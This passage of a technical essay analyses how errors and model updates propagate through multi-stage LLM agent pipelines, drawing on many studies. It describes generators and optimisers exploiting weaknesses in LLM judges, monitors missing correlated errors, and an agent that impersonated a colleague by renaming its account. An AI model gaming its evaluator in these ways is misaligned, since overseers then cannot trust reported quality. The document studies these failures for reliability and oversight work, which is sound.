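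The code that reads a stage's output affects whether anybody notices a format failure. Suppose the market-research harness is written to read one numbered subtask per line, but the planner writes a paragraph instead after its prompt is edited. Strict code would stop with an error, but lenient code might pass the paragraph to the executor as a single subtask, resulting in a thin report with no sign of a fault. Checking the plan's format would catch this failure, but not a missing subtask in a well-formed plan.

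### A better stage can make the pipeline worse

A pipeline can also get worse when every output is valid and the stage that changed has improved. The underlying problem is that machine-learning systems mix their inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how the system uses all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

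For example, suppose the old executor padded its notes with trivia, so the team told the synthesiser to cut each note by half. A new executor writes only what matters, but the synthesiser still cuts each note by half, as instructed, and now removes the caveat about plant-based milks. The report is worse even though the executor has improved.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained on the new inputs. The paper demonstrates this in a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates how far away things are and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A different training method cut the first model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the accuracy of one of the retrained car detectors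 fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a standard measure.

This happened because the new model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate beyond 20 metres, where most of the cars were. One pedestrian detector's accuracy fell even more, from 34.42 to 27.64, although it was tested only on people within 20 metres. It had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimates raised its accuracy from 30.53 to 34.20.

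Wu and colleagues' analysis also includes the possibility that two earlier models make opposite errors, which the later model has learned to cancel out. Correcting one error then removes information that the later model was using. In LLM pipelines, the prompts often cancel these errors, and nobody retrains the synthesiser when the executor changes. A mismatch between stages is therefore more likely than in their experiments, though rewriting a prompt takes much less work than retraining a detector.

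A change in one stage can also make the test data outdated. System P's team doubled the number of retrieved fragments from 10 to 20 but didn't update its reference answers, which then covered at most half of what the discovery stage returned. Someone testing each stage separately would have attributed the lower scores to the stages instead of the outdated reference answers.

### Model swaps in research agents

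Evidence from current agents is more mixed. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 research agents, some of them the same agent with different models. It reports that GPT-5 made several specialised agents worse but greatly improved ReAct, a simple loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The table below compares GPT-5 with the best earlier model tested in each agent. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

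| Agent | Task | Best earlier model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA | Literature reports | 87.7 ± 1.4 | 85.9 ± 1.6 |
| DataVoyager | Data analysis | 31.1 ± 5.0 | 29.6 ± 4.9 |
| Asta Code | Running research code | 16.3 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 9.4 |
| Table Synthesis | Literature tables | 41.6 ± 3.5 | 42.6 ± 3.5 |
| Smolagents Coder | Running research code | 16.8 ± 9.6 | 3.6 ± 4.8 |
| ReAct | Running research code | 22.6 ± 11.1 | 41.1 ± 12.9 |

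The losses in the three specialised agents are small, and all the intervals overlap. The comparison also favours the earlier models because it uses the best of several, and the top score will partly reflect luck. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 made the specialised agents worse, but better evidence that a stronger model does not reliably improve an agent built around another one. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in the same ReAct loop raised the score on running research code from 16.3 to 41.1, while Asta Code did not improve on the same task.

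Bragg and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, which would make it less adaptable to other workflows. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may handle unfamiliar workflows better.

A specialised harness can work with several models. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) cites the AstaBench result as a warning, and reports that its own harness for searching scientific papers helped all three models tested. On 199 literature questions, the harness raised accuracy from 0.387 to 0.874. But the paper compared each model with and without the harness. A harness could improve every model's results and still suit one model better than another, so a team about to upgrade needs to compare the old and new models inside the same harness.

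### New models with old memories

An agent with memory passes outputs to later models as well as later stages. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that took over an agent partway through a series of related tasks, such as shopping for parts that have to fit together. The new model received the complete history, including the old model's reasoning and tool calls. Its results were compared with those it got when it had done all the earlier tasks itself.

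Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's, partly because stronger models leave behind more correct work. But the pattern remained, though weaker, when Choi and colleagues kept only the runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures.

The new model also picked up the old one's habits. With its own history, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the 4-billion version. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model, in turn, wrote more detailed search queries after reading the larger one's. These habits may explain the change in results, but the experiment does not prove it, because the histories differed in other ways.

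Replacing the history with summaries reduced the copying. The larger model then completed 29.9% of the remaining tasks instead of 23.7%, though it still did worse than with its own history. The smaller model had been learning from a better one, and its completion rate fell from 28.6% to 14.7% with summaries.

Most upgrades replace a weaker model with a stronger one, and a stronger model performs worse with a history inherited from a weaker model than it would with its own. The upgraded agent may still perform better than the old one, but some effects of the upgrade may appear only as the old records drop out of the prompt.

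Many agents keep notes instead of full histories. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, write notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from their own notes or each other's.

| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

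Llama gained 9.9 points when it inherited Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost 13.3 points when it inherited Llama's. Most of this effect comes from the quality of the notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. A model can't recover a fact that the notes left out, and rewriting the notes in the style of the model that inherited them didn't help.

In the top row, however, a better stage makes the system worse. Qwen was much better at reading the full histories, scoring about 91% to Llama's 71%. Yet switching only the reader to Qwen in an all-Llama system would have lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9%. It is unclear why Qwen reads Llama's notes worse than Llama does.

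The models largely avoided this loss when they stored facts as records with fixed fields. Changing the writer then moved accuracy by about 0.1 points at most. However, Goyal and Ray designed those fields around the facts in their test, and real agents often need to remember things that nobody planned for. Both models are also small, and larger ones may write better notes and depend less on who wrote them.

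Search over stored memories can also degrade without an error message. Goyal and Ray upgraded the model that turns passages into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search uses to find relevant passages. Converting every passage to the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and converting half of them raised it by 5.0. That is only about a point less than half the full gain, so most of the shortfall came from leaving passages unconverted rather than from mixing the two versions. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software accepts the mixture and keeps returning results.

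## When small errors build up and when they are corrected

How much harm a small error does depends on how often it can affect later work and on whether anything corrects it. In the market-research agent, errors can build up over steps, because the executor uses the results of early searches in later ones. They can build up over stages, for example when the synthesiser writes from notes that answer the wrong subtask. They can also build up over cycles, if the executor stores its notes and reads them before starting on the next client's question.

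### The usual arithmetic

Suppose a run has $n$ steps and each step succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then

$$P = p^n$$

With 20 steps and 97% accuracy per step, about 54% of runs succeed. If a new model lowers the accuracy to 95%, only 36% succeed, so a drift of two points per step lowers the success rate by 18 points. With four stages, there are fewer places for an error to occur, and the same drift lowers the success rate from 89% to 81%.

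Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 97% accuracy per step, a model successfully completes half of its runs when the task is about 23 steps long. At 95%, its success rate is already down to half at about 14 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to make the optimistic point that small gains in step accuracy allow much longer tasks.

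The formula assumes, sometimes wrongly, that success needs every step, that steps fail independently, and that no step repairs an earlier one. The executor may be able to find the same sales figure in two places, so one failed search does no harm. Failures may also cluster in a few hard requests. In the extreme case, every step fails in 3% of runs and no step fails in the rest. The error rate per step is still 3%, but 97% of 20-step runs succeed, instead of the 54% given by the formula.

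If the average error rate per step stays the same, errors that cluster together leave more runs with none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks get longer, and concluded that errors are positively correlated across steps, which it says makes long tasks exponentially worse. However, a fall steeper than $p^n$, the success rate for $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, suggests that the error rate per step is higher in longer tasks.

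### Adding repair

A slightly richer model lets a run move between two states, sound and faulty. At each step, a sound run goes wrong with probability $a$ and a faulty run recovers with probability $r$. In the long run, the share of steps at which the run is sound is

$$\frac{r}{a + r}$$

With a 3% chance of going wrong and a 30% chance of recovering, that share is about 91%. It falls to about 86% if the chance of going wrong rises to 5%. For a run that starts sound, the share comes within two points of these values after about five steps and stays there. The same drift therefore causes a loss of five points, compared with 18 without repair.

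The formula $p^n$ gives the chance that a run has never gone wrong, whereas the repair model gives the chance that the run is sound at a particular step. The repair model suits a report, because the pipeline can correct a draft before the client sees it, but not an agent that sends emails or payments, because recovering at the next step doesn't undo an email sent to the wrong company.

The recovery rate $r$ can also drift. If $a$ stays at 3% but $r$ falls from 30% to 10%, the sound share drops to 77%, a much larger loss than more frequent errors caused. A team that measures only how often individual steps fail would not anticipate this loss. If $r$ falls to zero, the model reduces to $p^n$ again.

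These rates are only illustrations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to recorded agent runs, but its runs end in success or fatal failure, and it estimates the probability of reaching success first.

### A wrong choice at the first step

Say two Portuguese drinks companies have similar names and the executor looks up the wrong one. The next search might expose the mistake, or the executor might fill the report with the wrong company's figures. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested this kind of mistake in short office workflows. In one, an agent has to find a customer's account, add a note to it, update its renewal date and email its owner. After the first step, the instructions refer to the account only as "it" or "that account".

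One experiment planted a wrong identity in the history before the first step to test whether agents recover. It ran eight models on 160 workflows each, for a total of 1,280 runs per setup.

| Setup | Wrong actions | Fully correct runs | Unnecessary questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 907 | 29.2% | 743 |
| Identity locked from the start | 2,746 | 0% | 1,040 |
| Small model rechecks the original request | 189 | 25.2% | 2,056 |

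With no safeguard, the agents overcame the planted error completely in 29.2% of runs. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count wrong actions and don't report a recovery rate per step, so their results don't give a value for $r$. But they do allow a rough comparison with runs that used the lock, where the agents could hardly recover and took three times as many wrong actions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number rose from 52 to 442. As the authors say, the direction of this result is partly built in, because the lock forces the planted error forward.

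The recheck prevented most wrong actions, but it didn't help the agents complete more work. They often asked the user a question instead of acting, and slightly fewer runs were fully correct than with no safeguard.

The lock looks much better when the agent starts with the right account. Without a planted error or a safeguard, agents that had begun correctly switched to a wrong identity in 18% of runs, and the lock stopped this entirely. The lock makes the agent keep its first choice, right or wrong, which pushes both $a$ and $r$ in the repair model towards zero.

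One result looks like errors building up within a run. Among the 128 runs with at least three scored actions, the agents chose a wrong identity in 3% of cases at the first two actions and 28% at the third. But the third action may be harder. In the published example with three scored actions, the third is the email to the account's owner, which requires the agent to identify a person instead of an account. The eight models also shared the same workflows, so the 128 runs may cover as few as 16 workflows. Suresh Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks to be difficult and warn that their rates don't describe deployed agents.

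### Missed chances to recover

An early error is hard to notice once later work agrees with it, as with the near-duplicate client record in Pandey's pipeline. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that leave a filter out of a database query.

Agents often had the evidence they needed to correct an error but did not act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. The typical fault entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. The paper opens with an extreme case from outside these 95 runs. An agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a repository's location renamed its own account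 "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also report that agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and that no response removed the faulty state. This is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fixed its error in time would probably have succeeded.

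Recovery probably gets harder as runs get longer, because an agent has to know where it went wrong to repair its work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could identify the step at which a run failed. The best accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and 26.8% on long software tasks. The models were much better at detecting whether a run contained an error at all, which is enough for an agent to start over but not to repair its existing work.

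### Models that copy their own mistakes

A model can also become more likely to make new errors when its context contains its earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they tested it with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that errors carried over from earlier turns were not counted as new ones.

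Most of the models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

To find the cause, the researchers wrote artificial chat histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some smaller models became less accurate even when the history contained no errors, so length itself was part of the cause. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 handled the length, but they too made more errors when the history contained more.

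Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Many current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them, though turning reasoning off could bring it back. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped much less. Some ran out of room in the prompt sooner, and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works here because the model needs only the latest total.

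It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures on agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent can do that for other reasons, such as a search tool that never returns the right page.

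### Longer tasks can be harder from the start

Newer experiments show that a model can do worse on a long task even before errors build up. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the shared steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those first steps. The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, and these accounted for the largest part of the effect. A longer prompt could therefore make the market-research executor less accurate from its first search onwards.

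Zhao's result also makes it harder to interpret popular graphs that plot an agent's success rate against the time a human would need for each task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time could explain such curves. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, for example from 70% to 49%. Ord has since dropped the idea, and concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on.

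Zhao shows that a curve of this kind can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. Runs on the hard tasks fail early, so the average risk among the surviving runs falls from 5.5% at the start to about 2.2% after 20 steps, though no task has become safer. The curve could look the same even if the risk rose within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks help to tell these cases apart only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, which was not true in Zhao's experiments.

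### The 17.2-fold figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. In these teams, several agents work on a task in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their results. The other team designs in the paper let agents debate, put a coordinator in charge, or do both.

The figure cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The single agent in the comparison failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves more generally that a team of n independent agents, each handling one subtask, can fail at most n times as often as a single agent, and Kim and colleagues' teams mostly had three or four agents.

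Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification from the text of the agents' execution records, with the single agent set to 1. It has little to do with how often tasks failed, as their own success rates show:

| Design | Reported amplification | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
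| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Both | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Teams with a coordinator supposedly amplified errors more than fourfold but failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. In the paper's statistical model, amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. A separate count of factual errors is more useful. Teams of independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while designs in which agents checked each other's work averaged 22.7% fewer.

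None of this measures errors passing down a chain, because the independent agents worked in parallel. The closest test is PlanCraft, a crafting game in which each move depends on the last. A single agent succeeded in 56.8% of the tasks and a team of independent agents in 17.0%. But teams with a coordinator or debate also did much worse than the single agent, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to coordination using up a fixed budget. The PlanCraft result is therefore weak evidence about how errors accumulate, though it is a good reason not to split up a sequential task.

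### When an agent learns from its own output

Errors that build up over cycles follow a different rule. Suppose that $b$ is the share of the executor's stored notes that would be wrong even if it had started with a clean memory, and that each wrong note leads to $c$ further wrong notes in the next cycle. If each cycle's notes replace the last, the share of wrong notes changes as

$$e_{k+1} = b + c\,e_k$$

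When $c$ is below 1, the share settles at $b/(1-c)$. If $b$ is 3%, that is 6% when $c$ is 0.5 and 30% when $c$ is 0.9. When $c$ is 1 or more, the share keeps growing until few correct notes are left.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a decline that speeds up in this way. Its stability index combines 12 measures, such as how consistently agents choose tools and how often humans have to step in. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Drifted systems succeeded at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative fall of 42%.

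These numbers come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents, though some of the paper's wording makes them sound like field observations. The simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but not that real agents decline at this rate or that their decline speeds up. The comparison between stable and drifted systems is also partly circular, because Rath sorted them with an index that already included errors and human interventions. Rath suggests that agents' outputs become their own later inputs through shared memory, so that one wordy answer makes the next more likely to be wordy. This is plausible, but Rath didn't test it by switching the feedback off.

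The evidence from real models is thinner. Choi and colleagues found that models pick up habits from an inherited history, which suggests that $c$ is above zero but doesn't show how large it is. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still lists a verifiable model of error accumulation in long-running agents as work for the coming years. A team could roughly estimate $c$ for its own agent by planting a known error in a copy of the memory, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri did with the wrong account, and counting how many new notes repeat it.

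## Why the planner, executor and evaluator can change together

When the provider points the market-research team's alias at a new model, all four stages switch to it on the same day. Suppose the new model is less strict about sources than the old one. As the synthesiser, it includes more market shares without a source, and as the evaluator, it is less likely to flag them. The reports get worse, but the pass rate on the dashboard stays about the same.

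This is a case of joint drift, in which several stages, including the evaluator, drift over the same period from a shared cause. The stages don't have to drift in the same direction. The new model might write worse reports and also grade them more strictly, in which case the dashboard would show a larger drop in quality than actually occurred.

### Three reasons for stages to move together

A shared cause can be a new model behind an alias, a change in the serving software, or an edit to text that several prompts share. For example, if the team adds "be concise" to a house-style paragraph in its prompt library, every stage that loads the paragraph may change.

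Stages can also change together through propagation, where one stage drifts and the later ones behave differently only because their inputs have changed. In mutual adjustment, people or training software tune two stages, each using the other's output. For example, an engineer edits the synthesiser's prompt until the evaluator's scores rise, then edits the evaluator's prompt because the scores now look too generous.

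These can look alike on a dashboard. To tell them apart, the team can save the inputs each stage received in June and rerun them in December.

| Why the stages moved | Result of replaying the June inputs | Result of undoing one change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Several stages respond differently, all from the same date | Restoring the old model or text restores them all |
| Propagation | Only the stage that drifted responds differently | Restoring that stage also restores the later outputs |
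| Mutual adjustment | Both tuned stages respond differently, with changes that follow the rounds of tuning | Restoring one leaves the other changed |

Propagation can make even a pinned evaluator approve more bad work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026), three language models judged software fixes from 35 coding agents on 250 real issues, with automated tests as the reference. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from more capable agents more often (the rank correlation averaged 0.82). The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents. The comparison is between different agents, so it doesn't prove that upgrading one would have this effect. But the judges stayed the same throughout, so replaying old inputs to them would have shown no drift.

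### Tuning stages on each other

The components can adjust to each other without anyone training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that exploited cases where the judge's score differed from the real quality, because scores were easiest to raise there. The judge's own tuning similarly fitted its ten calibration cases better than it fitted human judgment in general.

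When the same weights both produce work and evaluate it, training can move the model a long way. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a small model to write, compare and repair programs. After five rounds, it had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as a version trained only to write programs, by a standard measure of distance between output distributions. After six rounds, it passed more of its training problems than after any earlier round, but its score on a separate benchmark had fallen from 79.6% to 77.4%.

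That loss is fewer than four problems out of 164, from a single training run. The extra training also weighted code repair 20 times as heavily as program comparison, so learning to judge probably explains little of the change. Batjargal and Tomuro didn't report whether the model became a worse judge.

Tuning stages together can also help the evaluator. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts a judge alongside the model it scores. The judge's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain on pairs where the worse answer is more polished. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a verifier made fewer errors when it trained together with the generator, and more errors when the researchers froze it and let the generator improve. Mutual adjustment therefore isn't a fault in itself, but a team can't tell from the score inside the loop whether the adjustment is helping.

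### What shared errors cost

An evaluator is useful only if it is right on at least some of the cases where the earlier stage is wrong. Say the executor and the evaluator each decide whether the same claims are true, and each is wrong on 10% of them. The claims are true or false, so if both models are wrong they agree, and nobody notices the error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which this happens:

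$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent. If the two error rates are equal, it is 1 when the errors always coincide.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Executor errors that the evaluator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
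| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A team that knows the two error rates but not the correlation can still set limits:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both wrong}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

If the evaluator and another component each have a 10% error rate, they can both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 10% of cases. If the evaluator's error rate is 5% instead, that range is 0 to 5%, and the overlap would be 0.5% if their errors were independent.

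The formula also gives an idea of how much joint drift can increase the shared error. If the executor and evaluator each have an error rate of 10%, with a correlation of 0.25, the shared error is 3.25%. If only the executor's error rate rises to 15%, the shared error grows to about 4.2%. If both rise to 15%, it reaches about 5.4%.

The correlation can change too. A new model might leave both error rates at 10% but raise the correlation to 0.5, which would make the shared error rate 5.5%. Testing each stage separately would miss this, because neither stage would have become less accurate.

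Measuring the shared error usually requires human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a lower limit on the shared error without labels, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

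### How often different models share errors

Using a different model for the evaluator helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models on two sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of résumé ratings. When two models were both wrong on one multiple-choice set (71 models, 14,042 questions), they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On the other multiple-choice set (349 models), the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

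Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the agreement among accurate models, since two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a different measure that subtracts the agreement you'd expect from the models' accuracy alone. They compared only models from different developers, so sharing a developer can't explain the trend. In a separate test, nine judges gave models whose mistakes resembled their own higher scores than those models' accuracy justified.

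Adding more judges has limited value when their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

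independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. People themselves disagreed on many of these items, so some of the "errors" are really minority opinions.

In a November 2026 study, Gorbett and colleagues examined what a team gains by choosing an evaluator from another model family. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. When the models answered in text, a pair of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time on average, partly because they said yes too readily. After the researchers lowered the rate of yes answers to correct for this, the figure fell to 13.3%, with an error correlation of 0.25.

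To compare model families, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The gain is small because, according to the formula, correlation produces only about half of the shared error. The rest comes from the models' own error rates, which switching families doesn't improve. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so the market-research team would do better to measure the shared error of the specific models it might use than to choose by company name. The probe results may not carry over exactly to evaluators that write their verdicts.

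### What a second reviewer adds

In ordinary review, a model has to find errors that nobody has pointed out. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. The same model or one from another company then reviewed them, in 900 sessions across ten setups.

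In the main comparison, a review by the same model in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, which is 41.2% of the 85 that at least one of them found. Both missed the remaining 65. With these counts, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses, so the reviews were far from independent.

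| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Same model twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Same model and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a second model. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher overall than the same-model reviewer.

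The automatic scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The scoring matched keywords against error descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English. Because the errors were planted, the study also can't show how well a model catches the mistakes it makes naturally.

### Errors that a model can neither fix nor recognise

A model may overlook a fault as the evaluator for the same reason it would fail to correct that fault as the executor. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by damaging good answers to 500 difficult questions. Some damaged answers reversed cause and effect, and others lacked an essential detail, much like the oat-milk report without its caveat.

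The researchers first asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers, with and without a hint about the fault. They then showed it two revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the fault, and asked which was better. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the fault without a hint, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed one.

Because another model wrote the revisions, a preference for its own text can't explain the gap. However, some faults may be hard for any model to detect, in which case an evaluator from a different company would do no better. The experiment supports the idea that a model's failures in the two roles are correlated, but it doesn't show that they are specific to that model.

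### Shared errors are not shared changes

All of this evidence on shared errors comes from single dates, but premise 3 is about change between dates. If the executor and the evaluator accept the same false claims in June and in December, their errors are correlated but neither has drifted. A new model could also have the same shared errors as the old one, yet change the executor's behavior on some cases and the evaluator's on quite different ones.

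To test premise 3 directly, write $p_{i,t}(x)$ for the chance that stage $i$ is wrong on item $x$ at date $t$. The change in that chance between dates $s$ and $t$ is

$$\Delta_i(x) = p_{i,t}(x) - p_{i,s}(x)$$

Stages 1 and 2 change together if $\Delta_1(x)$ and $\Delta_2(x)$ tend to rise and fall on the same items. A high correlation between the two stages' errors in both June and December doesn't show whether this happens.

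A model may also not behave the same way when it produces output as when it evaluates it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) had ten models produce something that met a condition, then asked the same model whether its output met that condition. The study covered 491 concepts and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when a model had given a valid example of a concept and 0.60 for lists of true examples. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on examples that were supposed to be invalid, so it contradicted itself more often than chance would predict.

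If a model already applies a concept differently when it writes and when it grades, an update could change one use and barely affect the other. So stages that share an alias are likely to change at the same time, but it is much less certain that they will change in the same way.

Greater consistency wouldn't necessarily make the pipeline safer. On a set of clinical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation among ten models in one field, but an evaluator that applies a mistaken idea exactly as the executor did will approve the executor's work.

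### Whether anyone has measured joint change

The nearest direct measurement comes from image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a model that makes images and also judges whether they fit the prompt. They trained it to earn high scores from its own judge. In one version, the judge shared the generator's weights, so training changed both. In the other, the judge used a frozen copy of the original weights.

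| | Judge shares the weights | Judge frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on a fixed test (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.812 before, 0.630 after | 0.812 before and after |
| Change in image quality on an outside benchmark | −9.4 points | −7.6 points |

The fixed test used pairs of good and bad images chosen before training, so the fall to 0.630 shows that the judge got worse. Freezing the judge prevented the two models from changing together, but image quality still fell almost as far because the generator learned to exploit the frozen judge's existing weaknesses. The frozen judge's scores also became less informative as the generator changed, with their correlation with the scores of a panel of outside judges falling from 0.76 to 0.18.

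In Chen and Pan's experiment, training rewards the generator for output that its judge rates highly. An alias switch doesn't reward the generator this way, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen in the market-research agent.

One suggestive case of a shared cause in language-model agents comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which ran the same protocol on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measure of coupling averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes the drop to an unannounced update, which is possible, but a fault in the test setup could also produce eight exact zeros. The comparison also doesn't measure how each role changed.

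*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) simulated a declining product and a changed judge at the same time. Li added the two changes separately, so the simulation provides no evidence about whether real updates link them.

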